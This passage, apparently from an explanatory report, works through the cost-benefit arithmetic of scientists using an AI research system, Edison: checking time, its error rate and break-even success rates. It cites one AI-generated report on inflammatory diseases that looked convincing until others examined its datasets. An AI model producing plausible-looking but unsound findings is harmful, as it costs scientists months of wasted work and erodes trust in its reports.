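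| 1 hour | 275 h (1.6 months) | 250 h (1.4 months) |
| 2 hours | 200 h (1.1 months) | 150 h (0.9 months) |

The saving is positive in every case but never more than a third of Edison's six months. An evaluator should take the checking time from a log, since people tend to underestimate how long they spend working with AI.

A scientist who checked nothing would appear to save 350 hours instead of 250. At Edison's error rate, about 21 of the 100 claims would be wrong. If full checking would have caught them all, skipping the 100 hours of checking saves time overall only if the errors waste less than about 5 hours each (100 ÷ 21).

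Even careful checking misses some errors. If the scientist misses two more errors than they would have made working alone, the 250 hours saved break even at 250 ÷ 2 = 125 hours lost per error. An error that wastes a day of computing leaves most of the saving intact, but two failed three-month experiments would waste several times the hours saved.

The result depends even more on how much of the run the scientist uses. If we count only the analyses and papers that support the discoveries in an average report, the estimate of unaided work falls from 370 hours to between 84 and 126. With the same 120 hours of preparation and checking, the scientist would save 6 hours at best and lose 36 at worst.

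If the scientist uses nothing from a run, the 120 hours spent preparing and checking it are lost. Suppose every run takes those 120 hours, and some yield 370 hours of useful work while the rest yield nothing. The scientist then breaks even, on average, when 32% of runs succeed (120 ÷ 370).

If the scientist can reject a useless report after 10 hours of reading, a failed run wastes 30 hours instead of 120, and only about 11% of runs have to succeed. But rejecting a report that early may be difficult. The report on inflammatory diseases looked convincing until Gulluoglu and colleagues examined the datasets behind it.
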